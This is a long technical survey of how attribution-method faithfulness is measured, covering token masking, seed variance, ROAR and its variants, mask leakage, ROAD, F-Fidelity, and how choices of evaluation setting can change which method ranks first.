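Hase and colleagues compared techniques for removing tokens to find which produce text least strange to a model. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa with ten seeds per task on SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and on SST-2, where it classifies the sentiment of film reviews. They then removed 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens at random and measured the fall in accuracy. Each technique removed the same tokens, so a larger fall suggests a stranger input.

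They compared five techniques:

- blocking the token inside the network's attention computation
- replacing it with the mask token
- cutting it out, which shortens the text
- setting its internal vector to zero
- averaging the predictions over words that a language model suggests for the gap.

Attention blocking and the mask token reduced accuracy the least. Zero vectors lowered it by up to 10.45 points more than the mask token did, and cutting tokens out lowered it by up to 4.72 points more than attention blocking did. Surprisingly, averaging over suggested words, which produces the most natural text, was often more than 10 points worse than the best technique.

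That last comparison wasn't quite fair, because Hase and colleagues used only one random masking of each text for Averaging, which was slow. For the other four techniques, they used ten and took a majority vote. With 80% of the tokens removed, ten maskings together leave about 89% of the text visible to the model, compared with 20% for one.

### Training on masked text

Choosing a better technique reduces the problem, but Hase and colleagues propose a stronger remedy. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5 to 50% of the tokens. Masked inputs are then no longer new to the model when the evaluator uses them. In the dictionary example, this would push the output for the mask token towards the share of positive words in the dictionary, whatever the seed.

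The training made models up to 22.9 points more robust to removal and nearly erased the differences between the techniques tested, which did not include averaging because it was too slow for training. On ordinary test data across six datasets, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average.

The faithfulness scores changed much more. Hase and colleagues trained ten BERT models per dataset in each way and computed sufficiency (lower is better) and comprehensiveness (higher is better) on 500 texts. The table gives results for SNLI in percentage points, with 95% intervals. Anchors looks for a small set of tokens that almost always preserves the prediction. Random search tries random sets of tokens and keeps the best-scoring one, while Parallel Local Search improves ten random sets by swapping tokens.

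| Method | Sufficiency, standard training | Sufficiency, masked training | Comprehensiveness, standard training | Comprehensiveness, masked training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.00 ± 2.02 | 27.08 ± 1.68 | 82.18 ± 2.82 | 75.34 ± 1.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.76 ± 3.27 | 32.91 ± 2.36 | 34.01 ± 2.55 | 43.22 ± 2.28 |
| Anchors | 11.93 ± 1.53 | 30.96 ± 1.87 | 55.72 ± 2.60 | 48.86 ± 2.38 |
| Random search | −1.54 ± 0.96 | 15.38 ± 1.39 | 87.36 ± 2.47 | 84.63 ± 1.68 |
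| Parallel Local Search | −1.65 ± 1.07 | 14.16 ± 1.38 | 87.95 ± 2.55 | 86.18 ± 1.45 |

On sufficiency, Anchors scores better than LIME after standard training but worse after masked training, and the intervals don't overlap in either case. With masked training, Integrated Gradients improves on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, while the other four methods get worse. It still scores below LIME, but the gap in sufficiency shrinks from 23.76 points to 5.83. Among all eight methods tested on SNLI, 5 of 28 pairs change order on sufficiency and 1 on comprehensiveness.

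The negative sufficiency scores mean that the standard models were on average more confident when given only a few selected tokens than when given the whole text. Hase and colleagues argue that such sets of tokens are easy to find because a model's confidence on unfamiliar inputs can jump to 0 or 1. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, masked training lowered random search's comprehensiveness from 55.78 to 31.62.

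Comprehensiveness may also have fallen because masked training taught the model to use redundant evidence. A masked copy keeps its label, so the model learns to answer from whatever evidence is left. If either of two words is enough to predict the label, a standard model may rely on one of them, but masked training encourages the model to use either. Removing the top-ranked word then affects the prediction less because the model can still use the other. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of making masked inputs familiar.

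### What the intervals reveal about seeds

In these results, Hase and colleagues compare two kinds of training and report averages over their models, not scores for each seed. Their intervals do take the seed into account, because they used a bootstrap that resampled both the texts and the seeds 100,000 times. A bootstrap draws new samples from the existing results, with replacement, and recalculates the average each time. Resampling only the texts would have shown how the average might change with other texts but the same trained models.

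The width of the intervals is some indirect evidence of how much the seed matters. On Evidence Inference, a dataset of questions about clinical trials, Parallel Local Search had a comprehensiveness of 56.31 ± 9.81 after standard training. Even if every text scored 0 or 100, the choice of 500 texts would account for only about ± 4.3. The rest must come from the seeds, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 14 points or more between training runs.

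After masked training, the interval was ± 3.91, which differences between texts alone could explain. In the main results, comprehensiveness intervals narrowed in 39 of 40 combinations of dataset and method, which fits the argument that masked training reduces the seed's influence. This is far from conclusive, because comprehensiveness was usually lower after masked training, which can itself reduce the spread, and sufficiency intervals narrowed in only 23 of 40 cases. The large spread on Evidence Inference may also reflect how confident each model was on the intact texts, since the models were right only 59% of the time.

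### Does the seed matter if there is only one model?

Hase and colleagues accept that a deployed classifier's response to a masked input is a fact about that classifier, whatever seed produced it. An important use of faithfulness scores therefore remains valid, namely comparing how well attribution methods predict what that model does when tokens are replaced with mask tokens. Scores computed after retraining on masked text would apply to a different model.

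The reply doesn't justify the usual interpretation of the score. In the dictionary example, a comprehensiveness of 0.05 is correct in that masking "wonderful" barely changes the output. But this doesn't mean the model ignores the word, because the mask token happens to produce a similar output. Removing the word another way might give a different score. Results from one fixed model also can't show that a method works best for an architecture or a training recipe, since the ranking could change with another seed.

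When a training recipe is underspecified, the seed affects which features the model learns to use, and a faithful attribution has to show that. This weakens Hase and colleagues' argument that people don't expect the seed to influence an explanation. The seed's influence is a problem only when it comes from arbitrary responses to masked inputs.

Sometimes even this distinction cannot be drawn. The models f = x₁ and f = x₂ agree on all real data and differ only on inputs such as (0, 1), which never occur. Which feature each model relies on is therefore defined by how it responds to unfamiliar inputs. Masked training would teach both models to use either feature, which would reduce the effect of the seed but also change the reliance that the attribution was supposed to describe.

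### Scores for individual seeds

Few studies measure this directly. Zafar and colleagues compared the attributions of two trained classifiers but not their faithfulness scores, which they report for only one of the two and for a version with untrained top layers. Crothers and colleagues nonetheless cite them for the claim that models differing only in their starting weights get dramatically different faithfulness scores.

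Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) report scores for each seed in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*. They trained four kinds of network to classify defect patterns on semiconductor wafers, with three seeds each. They computed Deletion scores (lower is better) on 198 images per seed, with zero as the replacement value. Attention Rollout combines the attention weights from all layers of a transformer. The random control uses one seed per network.

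| Network and attribution method | Deletion, three seeds | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544, 0.514, 0.519 | 0.508 |
| ResNet18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.486, 0.512, 0.485 | 0.498 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440, 0.413, 0.444 | 0.475 |
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.221, 0.223, 0.188 | 0.480 |

The standard deviation between seeds is below 0.02 in every row, and the order of the four rows is the same whichever runs are compared. ViT-Tiny's lead is far too large to be due to the seed. The order of DenseNet and ResNet is much less certain, because their closest runs differ by only 0.002. If the two were equally good, all three runs of one would still rank above all three runs of the other about one time in ten.

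The Grad-CAM scores are close to those of a random ordering, so they may be steady across seeds because the heatmaps contain little information about the model. Each row of the table uses a different method and a different network, so the table doesn't rank attribution methods on one model.

One further experiment does compare methods on the same networks. Jia and colleagues scored the attention weights from only the last layer of the three ViT-Tiny models and got 0.340, 0.401 and 0.359. Attention Rollout was better by at least 0.117 in every pairing of runs. This is direct evidence that a ranking can hold when the seed changes, but it covers only two methods with a large gap between them.

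The seed affected the scores much less here than the value used to replace pixels did. ViT-Tiny's score varied by at most 0.035 across seeds. Replacing pixels with blur instead of zero raised one ViT-Tiny model's score from 0.221 to 0.693 and moved the model from first place to third.

The small spread between seeds may not come entirely from training. Scores varied so much from image to image that using a different set of 198 images would shift an average by roughly 0.017 to 0.020, about as much as changing the seed did. The images could account for most of the spread if they changed along with the seed, but if they stayed the same, the spread comes from the models.

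The results also leave out a failed training run. With seed 42, Swin-Tiny's balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over classes) got stuck at 23.4%, so Jia and colleagues replaced that run with one using seed 7. Their bootstrap resampled images but not seeds, and they warn that it doesn't capture the full uncertainty between training runs. For ViT-Tiny, it gave an interval from 0.192 to 0.231, but one of the three runs averaged 0.188, below that range.

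### Seeds that leave the model unchanged

A paper that reports results "over several seeds" may have trained the model it explains only once. The seeds may instead be for training the attribution method, if it needs training, or for retraining models on damaged data, as some benchmarks do.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) trained a method for attributing a language model's outputs to its internal parts with three seeds, keeping the language model fixed. The standard deviation of the method's main score across seeds was 0.03 or less for most combinations of task and model. It was 0.43 for a Llama model on a set of hard science questions, where the seed used for the headline result scored 2.99 and the average across seeds was 2.50.

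In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), the seed determined only which 20 internal features of a language model were tested. The faithfulness score was the correlation between each feature's attributed importance and its measured effect. The published seed gave −0.083, which suggests no useful relation, but the average over ten seeds was 0.264, with a 95% interval from 0.149 to 0.382. The model was the same every time, so these results don't measure the effect of retraining, but they show that a single draw of 20 features can be misleading.

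## What does a score from retrained models measure?

Hase and colleagues made masked text familiar to a model by adding it to the training data. An older approach leaves the model under study unchanged and trains new models on damaged data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced this approach for images as ROAR (Remove And Retrain).

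### From damaged images to a score

The evaluator uses a trained network to compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets, then replaces the top-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the mean colour. The evaluator trains a new network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, on the damaged training images. Its accuracy on the damaged test images is the result for 10%. The evaluator repeats this for 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels. As with Deletion, lower accuracy is better.

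Researchers retrain the network because the damaged images are out of distribution for the original one. Hooker and colleagues measured how much this matters by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs fell from 76.68% accuracy to 0.5%, while networks retrained on the damaged photographs reached 63.53 ± 0.13%. So about 63 of the 76 points the original network lost came from unfamiliar images rather than missing information.

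The full experiment compared 18 ways of ranking pixels on ImageNet, Food-101 and Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs. For each ranking method, Hooker and colleagues damaged each dataset at five levels, both by removing the top-ranked pixels and by keeping only those pixels, which made 540 damaged datasets. They trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in all.

The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the rankings. One kind of damage leaves only the lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels, and the other leaves only the highest-ranked tenth. SmoothGrad-Squared computes an attribution on 15 noisy copies of the image, squares the results and averages them.

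| Ranking | ImageNet, top 90% removed | ImageNet, top 10% kept | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random control | 63.53 | 63.60 | 38.12 | 37.24 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 67.63 | 56.08 | 57.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 70.38 | 60.30 | 62.64 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from gradients | 11.09 | 63.25 | 12.40 | 55.32 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from Guided Backpropagation | 15.53 | 62.42 | 5.21 | 49.32 |

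Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation almost always did worse than random ordering when pixels were removed, though Guided Backpropagation did slightly better than random on all three datasets when only 10% of the pixels were removed. SmoothGrad-Squared did far better than random. Its best version was the one built on gradients for ImageNet and Food-101, and the one built on Guided Backpropagation for Birdsnap.

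### The retrained networks are not the one explained

ROAR's scores come from retrained networks, but the attributions describe the original network. Only the masks, which mark the removed pixels, carry over from the original network to the retrained ones. The score therefore depends on the masks, the data and the training recipe. Two original networks with the same masks get the same score, even if the attribution is correct for only one of them.

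ROAR cannot distinguish the correct ranking from the wrong one on the dataset with two identical features, x₁ = x₂. Suppose the original model is f = x₁, so the correct ranking puts x₁ first and the wrong one puts x₂ first. When x₁ is removed from the dataset, a new model learns to use x₂ and stays 100% accurate. Accuracy also stays at 100% when x₂ is removed first. Deletion on the original model did distinguish the rankings, with scores of 0.333 and 0.667 respectively.

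Retraining is also underspecified, in the sense of D'Amour and colleagues, because the damaged data do not determine which of the remaining features a new model will use. If we add a third copy, x₃, and remove x₁, five training runs might use x₂, x₃ or any mixture of the two, and all five would be 100% accurate. Equal test accuracy is part of the definition of underspecification, so it can't be evidence against it. Two ImageNet networks that are each 63.5% accurate need not be right about the same photographs. In the extreme case, exactly one of them could be right on 73% of the test set.

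Hooker and colleagues describe the variance between their five runs as very low, which is good evidence that someone who retrained on the same masks would get nearly the same accuracy. Finding out whether the five networks use the same features would require examining the networks themselves, for instance by comparing their attributions. The runs also don't show how the scores depend on the original network's seed, because all the masks for a dataset came from a single stored checkpoint.

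### How good is the defence?

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining changes the model, but they defend ROAR by interpreting both possible results. If accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. If it doesn't drop, either those inputs weren't useful to the model or the remaining inputs contain the same information.

The first of these inferences is sound but limited. If the original network had ignored every removed pixel, the same function would still work on the damaged images, and retraining could have found it. A drop therefore suggests that the original network used some of the removed pixels, provided the retraining went well. But when 90% of the pixels are missing, this conclusion is too weak to rank methods.

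Suppose again that the model is f = x₁, with x₂ a copy of x₁, and let x₃ now be pure noise. Method A ranks the features x₁, x₃, x₂, which is a correct ranking. Method B ranks them x₂, x₁, x₃, which puts the wrong feature first. Accuracy after retraining falls to chance after two removals in B's order but takes three in A's, because the retrained model can use x₂ until it is removed. ROAR therefore gives B the better score.

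For the case where accuracy doesn't drop, Hooker and colleagues offer an experiment on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carry information about the label. Each example is

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

where the label is whether z is positive, a is zero for the twelve uninformative features, and η is noise that all 16 features share. They remove the twelve uninformative features first, which they call the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, the accuracy of a least squares model falls quickly. With ROAR, it stays flat until those twelve features (75%) are gone. They conclude that ROAR correctly exposes a bad ranking and that scoring without retraining does not.

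The least squares solution suggests another reading. It gives feature i a weight proportional to

aᵢ − dᵢ(a·d) / (|d|² + 0.01)

which is generally not zero when aᵢ is zero. The model uses the "uninformative" features to subtract the shared noise. It does rely on them, so the fall without retraining is a correct finding about this model. ROAR's flat curve is correct too, but it is a finding about the data: without those features, one can still train an accurate model. In general, a ROAR score measures how well a new model can learn the label from whatever the masks leave behind.

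### Recomputing the attribution after each step

Text is often redundant. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) give the example of a review that calls a movie great and adds that the writer really liked it. Masking "great" has little effect, because "liked" is still there. To address this, they propose Recursive ROAR, which masks 10% of the tokens, retrains the model, computes new attributions on the retrained model, and repeats the process with another 10%. Once the model can no longer use "great", it has to rely on "liked", and a faithful attribution should then rank "liked" near the top.

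In the example with methods A and B, recursion would score A fairly. Once x₁ is removed, the new model uses x₂, and A's next attribution would rank x₂ first. But from the second step onwards, the attributions no longer describe the original model, so recursion solves the redundancy problem by making the score depend even less on that model.

Hooker and colleagues considered recomputing the attributions but thought it necessary only for models such as decision stumps, which ignore most of their inputs. They said their experiments showed no need for it with deep networks. Madsen and colleagues found that on Diabetes, a set of health records averaging more than 2,000 tokens, plain gradients count as faithful only when the attributions are recomputed.

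To get one number from each curve, they compare it with the curve for masking random tokens:

score = (area between the random curve and the method's curve) / (area between the random curve and the floor)

The floor is the model's performance when every token is masked. A method scores 100% if it brings performance down to the floor immediately, zero if it does as well as a random ordering, and below zero if it does worse.

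They applied this to eight datasets with two architectures, RoBERTa and an older recurrent network called a BiLSTM, using five seeds. The table gives the RoBERTa results in percent, with each score's 95% interval in brackets. IMDB and SST contain film reviews, Anemia is another set of health records, and the three bAbI tasks are artificial stories with questions that require one, two or three sentences of the story to answer.

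| Dataset | Performance on intact text | Gradient | Gradient×Input | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 95 | 25.4 (23.4 to 28.5) | 16.9 (13.9 to 18.0) | **35.1** (33.4 to 37.5) |
| SNLI | 91 | 50.7 (49.9 to 51.8) | 41.0 (40.5 to 41.4) | **56.7** (55.6 to 57.7) |
| SST | 94 | 26.1 (23.9 to 27.7) | 18.6 (14.0 to 22.7) | **32.9** (31.4 to 34.7) |
| Anemia | 86 | **18.2** (4.4 to 30.0) | 8.8 (−14.0 to 31.5) | 12.5 (5.5 to 23.8) |
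| Diabetes | 76 | **57.9** (38.1 to 72.3) | 53.4 (24.1 to 76.6) | 26.1 (1.0 to 38.1) |
| bAbI-1 | 100 | **64.2** (61.6 to 66.8) | 52.1 (48.4 to 53.9) | 48.2 (42.5 to 52.3) |
| bAbI-2 | 100 | **57.8** (55.8 to 59.8) | 48.1 (44.6 to 51.3) | 42.0 (37.2 to 45.8) |
| bAbI-3 | 81 | **34.0** (18.9 to 48.6) | 22.4 (10.0 to 38.3) | −27.9 (−77.0 to −9.9) |

Integrated Gradients is the best of the three methods on IMDB, SNLI and SST and the worst on all three bAbI tasks. Its interval doesn't overlap the plain gradient's in any of the six cases, so near-ties don't explain the reversal. The ranking also depends on the architecture. On SNLI, Integrated Gradients scores 56.7 with RoBERTa but −13.9 (±5.0) with the BiLSTM, where it comes last. But the plain gradient beats Gradient×Input on every dataset with RoBERTa.

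The widest interval, for Integrated Gradients on bAbI-3, runs from −77.0 to −9.9. Unstable training probably explains part of it, since the models' accuracy on intact text already has an interval from 61% to 88%. Diabetes is more interesting. There the models' performance on intact text has an interval of less than a point either way, and yet the interval for Gradient×Input runs from 24 to 77. Models that look almost equally good have led to very different scores, which is what one would expect from an underspecified recipe. (Training on heavily masked records could also be unstable, and the score doesn't separate the two.)

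Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that, because they retrain the model, their score evaluates an architecture and not a specific trained model. They suggest using the intervals to judge what to expect from one model. But an interval for the average of five models is too narrow for this, because the range for a single new model would be at least twice as wide.

### Ten percent at a time, or one token

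A 10% step can mask dozens of tokens, and the recursion can't remove redundancy properly if it masks many tokens before recomputing importance. Madsen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment one token at a time, up to ten tokens. Performance fell further even though they masked fewer tokens. For RoBERTa on bAbI-3 with plain gradients, performance was 65% after a single step of about 30 tokens and 30% after ten single tokens. On Diabetes with Integrated Gradients, it was 65% after about 51 tokens and 55% after ten.

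They report that the smaller steps affect the results but not the conclusions. The general conclusion that faithfulness depends on the task does hold, but the details changed a good deal. With 10% steps and the BiLSTM, Integrated Gradients has the highest score on IMDB and the lowest on all three bAbI tasks. With single tokens, it is the worst method on IMDB and among the best on bAbI. The step size may not be the only cause, because the stopping point also changed to ten tokens, which is only about 6% of an average IMDB review.

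The paper also describes its area score as invariant to step size. This is reasonable for the averaging formula, which weights each stretch of the curve by its length, but in the recursion the step size also determines which tokens are masked and which models are trained.

### Masks that give away the class

A retrained network can learn from the shape of the missing region as well as from the pixels that remain. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical task where the class is whether an object is on the left or the right of the image. A good attribution ranks the object's pixels highest, so they are removed. The retrained network stays accurate by using the position of the hole they leave, so the good attribution gets a bad score.

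This happens with ordinary images too. The original network has processed the whole image before anyone computes the mask, so the mask can encode the network's prediction. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone for CIFAR-10. With masks from a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

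They separate the two sources of information with an identity. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the damaged image, and let I(A; B) be mutual information, the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the evaluator wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third cancels the second if the mask is hard to recover from the damaged image. If the gaps are filled with a constant colour, the mask is easy to recover, so the third term is close to zero and the left side includes nearly all of the mask's information.

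Leakage would also explain why, in Hooker and colleagues' results, the pixels at both ends of the Integrated Gradients ranking are much more useful than a random selection. On Birdsnap, a model retrained on a random tenth of the pixels reaches 37 or 38% accuracy, compared with 62.64% for the highest-ranked tenth and 60.30% for the lowest-ranked tenth. Another possible reason is that the ranking uses signs, and the strongly negative pixels at the bottom may also be informative. Squaring the attributions, which removes the signs, was enough to raise the basic methods from below the random control to slightly above it.

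Text has its own form of leakage. Madsen and colleagues compute each explanation for the text's true label, so "bad" may get masked in negative reviews but not in positive ones. After masking, a visible "bad" is then a sign of a positive review. Performance on bAbI-3 rose slightly at 60% masking, although less of the text was visible. They argue that because leakage keeps accuracy up, it can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

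### Filling gaps so that they don't show

Rong and colleagues reduce leakage with noisy linear imputation, which fills in missing pixels in a way that makes the mask harder to detect. They set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting the four direct neighbours by 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones by 1/12 each. When neighbours are missing too, the equations depend on each other and have to be solved together. They then add a little random noise to keep a network from identifying the filled pixels by their exact averages.

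The table gives Spearman correlations between rankings of eight attribution methods, with a constant colour and with the new filling.

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, constant | CIFAR-10, noisy linear | Food-101, constant | Food-101, noisy linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, both retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| MoRF and LeRF, neither retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
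| MoRF, retrained and not | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| LeRF, retrained and not | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With the new filling, retraining hardly changes the ranking on either dataset. Rong and colleagues conclude that evaluators can skip retraining, and they call the resulting score ROAD (Remove And Debias). Scoring one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR. ROAD also avoids the objection about substitute models, because it runs the original network.

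The evidence that ROAD gives consistent rankings is weaker. On Food-101, agreement between the two removal orders fell from 0.32 with retraining to −0.03 without it. Rong and colleagues think this happened because the curves lie very close together. Duan and colleagues also found no strong agreement when they tried ROAD. Rong and colleagues doubt that perfect agreement between the orders is desirable, since a method may be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

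### Blurring a heatmap improves its score

Song, Cha and Seo (2026) found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that blurring a heatmap usually improves its ROAR result, even though the blur uses no information from the network or the image. Their argument starts from the data processing inequality, which implies that altering a signal without outside information can't add information to it. A blurred heatmap therefore contains no more information about the network than the original.

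They prove that a heatmap can lose all its information about the model and still get a better score. The input consists of two independent coin flips, x₁ and x₂, and the label equals x₁. An attribution method ranks x₁ first in half of all cases and x₂ first in the other half, depending on the model. After the evaluator sets the top feature to zero, the best accuracy that retraining can reach is 75%. Replacing every attribution with a fixed one that always ranks x₁ first removes any connection with the model, but it lowers accuracy to 50%, the best possible ROAR result. The proof shows only that this can happen, since a fixed attribution that always ranked x₂ first would get the worst possible result.

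Song and colleagues tested the effect of smoothing in practice on nine kinds of heatmap, including a random one, across three image datasets and three levels of pixel removal, giving 81 comparisons for each filter. Gaussian blur improved the average ROAR result in 76 of them, and a filter that takes the local maximum improved it in 74. For ROAD, the numbers were 78 and 76, so smoothing still improves results when the removed pixels are filled in more subtly.

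This does not yet prove that the score is faulty, because blurring can make a noisy heatmap more useful without adding information, just as an average of several poor measurements is more useful than any one of them. If the important pixels lie together, a blurred ranking may well be more accurate.

Another of their comparisons is harder to dispute because it uses no heatmaps. On CUB-200, another set of bird photographs, they removed either random single pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area. With half of the image removed, retrained networks reached 70.99% accuracy for scattered pixels and 28.15% for the rectangle. With 90% removed, they reached 61.95% and 5.33%. Neither mask contains any information about a network, so any method that removes compact regions can easily beat a control that removes scattered pixels.

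This casts some doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared, whose lead over the random control may come partly from the shape of its masks. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared seemed to remove whole objects, while the basic methods removed scattered pixels. Across the methods that Song and colleagues tested, mask compactness accounted for 82 to 95% of the variance in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

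A different objection to ROAR is that it ignores the sizes of the attributions. Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, give the example of two images that differ by 1 in one pixel and by 2 in another. The attribution (1, 2) matches this difference and (2, 1) does not, but both do equally well under ROAR because the images become indistinguishable only once both pixels are removed. Their alternative subtracts the attribution from the image, repairs the result with a diffusion model, and retrains. This takes the sizes into account, but it still scores retrained networks instead of the original, and the diffusion model also affects the score.

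### Fine-tuning once

An evaluator can also train a single model to handle missing features and use it for every attribution method. This training doesn't use the attributions, so the model can't learn to predict the class from their masks. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) do this in *F-Fidelity* by fine-tuning a copy of the original network on inputs with random parts missing.

They also limit how much the evaluator removes. If the input has N features and fine-tuning removed at most a share β of them, the evaluator takes the s top-ranked features and removes a random share of those,

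min(α, βN/s)

where α is the share the evaluator would otherwise choose. With N = 1,000, β = 0.1, s = 500 and α = 0.5, the formula gives 0.2, so 100 features go instead of 250. The damaged input then never lacks more than the inputs in fine-tuning did.

To test the score, Zheng and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of noise into the output of an established attribution method. This gave them six versions, from intact to fully random, whose correct order they knew. The table gives the rank correlation between each score's ordering and the correct one for a ResNet, with the top-ranked features removed. The signs are reversed from the paper's, so 1 means the correct order. R-Fidelity removes a random share of the top features but skips the fine-tuning.

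| Score | SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | −0.63 |
| R-Fidelity | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR ranks the six versions in almost exactly the wrong order. The test relies on the assumption that the intact heatmap is better than noise, which seems safe here because all four scores recovered the correct order when the evaluator kept the top-ranked features instead. A bias toward blurry masks can't explain the error, since intact Grad-CAM maps are smooth and noise makes them less so. Zheng and colleagues attribute the error to leakage and possible convergence problems, but they don't test either separately.

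F-Fidelity did best, but R-Fidelity matched it in two of the three columns, so much of the improvement may come from removing less of the input. On film-review sentences with a recurrent network, even plain removal recovered the correct order, so fine-tuning could not improve the result.

F-Fidelity still scores a fine-tuned copy rather than the original network. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid this mismatch by deploying the same fine-tuned model that they score. They object to retraining because it takes a lot of computation, leaks the label and measures a different model from the one being explained. Their method fine-tunes RoBERTa with half the examples in each batch masked, at rates from 0 to 100%. Performance on unmasked text did not suffer on the 16 datasets tested, though training sometimes failed to converge on two of the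 bAbI tasks.

The new scores keep the recursion but need no further training. On bAbI-2, Integrated Gradients (ranked by absolute value) came last of three methods under Recursive ROAR but comes first under the new scores, with 98.3 against 96.3 for the plain gradient and 92.0 for Gradient×Input. Its 2-point lead over the gradient is well within the intervals, but it no longer trails by 15.8 points. On SST-2, the order of the three methods stays the same. The two papers use different models and score them differently, so either difference, or both, could have removed the deficit on bAbI-2.

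## Can settings be picked so that a chosen method wins?

On the MNIST digits, Saliency beat LRP when uniform noise replaced the removed pixels, but LRP won when blur replaced them. Both replacements are common, so a researcher could make either method win with an ordinary test. Wickstrøm and colleagues investigated how far a researcher could manipulate results this way, treating the choice of settings as an attack on the evaluation.

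### Two searches

They define two optimisation problems. In both, the model f, the input x and the attributions stay fixed, and the researcher picks a setting a from a set A of values that others in the field would accept. Intra-manipulation looks for the setting that gives one method its best score:

maximise F(f, x, e, a, b, c) over all a in A

Inter-manipulation tries to improve the score of a target method m relative to its rivals:

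maximise F(f, x, eₘ, a, b, c) − Σ F(f, x, eₖ, a, b, c) over all a in A

where the sum covers every rival method k. Both formulas assume that higher scores are better. The experiments use a Deletion score, where lower is better, so F needs a minus sign in both.

Three settings could vary. The step size was 14, 28 or 56 pixels (112, 224 or 448 for ImageNet). The replacement value was Gaussian noise, uniform noise or blur. The attributions were either normalised or not. This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations, few enough to try them all.

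Wickstrøm and colleagues scored LRP, Saliency and KernelSHAP on 1,000 images each from MNIST and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes), 500 chest X-rays from PneumoniaMNIST, and 100 photographs from ImageNet. They used a ResNet18 for ImageNet and LeNet, a small network, for the other datasets. They started with uniform noise, no normalisation and the middle step size.

### Improving one method's score

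Intra-manipulation lowered all twelve scores by 66 to 82%. LRP's score on MNIST fell from 25.20 to 7.86. On every dataset, each method's tuned score was far better than its rivals' untuned scores, so a paper could make any of the three methods seem to win by tuning only that one. Wickstrøm and colleagues warn that the tuned scores aren't comparable with each other, because each may come from a different setting.

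Much of this improvement is probably just a change of units. The scores fit an area measured in steps and not as a share of the image, in which case doubling the step size roughly halves every score. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so steps of 14, 28 and 56 pixels give 56, 28 and 14 measurements. Straight lines joining them span 55, 27 and 13 steps. Dividing three sets of MNIST scores from the second search by these numbers gives almost the same average outputs each time:

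| Method | Starting setting | Setting chosen for Saliency | Setting chosen for KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 / 27 = 0.933 | 51.41 / 55 = 0.935 | 12.07 / 13 = 0.928 |
| Saliency | 20.23 / 27 = 0.749 | 41.57 / 55 = 0.756 | 9.72 / 13 = 0.748 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 / 27 = 0.887 | 49.25 / 55 = 0.895 | 11.53 / 13 = 0.887 |

KernelSHAP's score apparently halved here without any real change in the test. But units can't explain all of the improvement in the first search. LRP's tuned score of 7.86 corresponds to an average output of at most 0.605, down from 0.933, so the replacement value must have mattered too.

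### Changing the winner

Inter-manipulation compares all three methods under the same setting, so a change of units can't affect which one wins. The table gives the scores at the starting setting and at the settings chosen to favour each method, with the best score in bold.

| Dataset | Method | Starting setting | Chosen for LRP | Chosen for Saliency | Chosen for KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
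| MNIST | LRP | 25.19 | **37.79** | 51.41 | 12.07 |
| | Saliency | **20.23** | 46.23 | **41.57** | **9.72** |
| | KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 50.77 | 49.25 | 11.53 |
| FashionMNIST | LRP | 21.46 | 35.42 | 43.80 | 43.80 |
| | Saliency | **15.65** | **34.75** | **31.83** | **31.83** |
| | KernelSHAP | 21.45 | 41.42 | 37.36 | 37.36 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | LRP | **21.31** | **43.53** | 25.86 | 26.42 |
| | Saliency | 23.28 | 47.42 | **19.61** | 19.95 |
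| | KernelSHAP | 22.06 | 45.30 | 19.99 | **19.55** |
| ImageNet | LRP | 129.61 | 128.02 | 167.14 | 74.93 |
| | Saliency | **124.93** | **123.93** | **147.56** | **74.21** |
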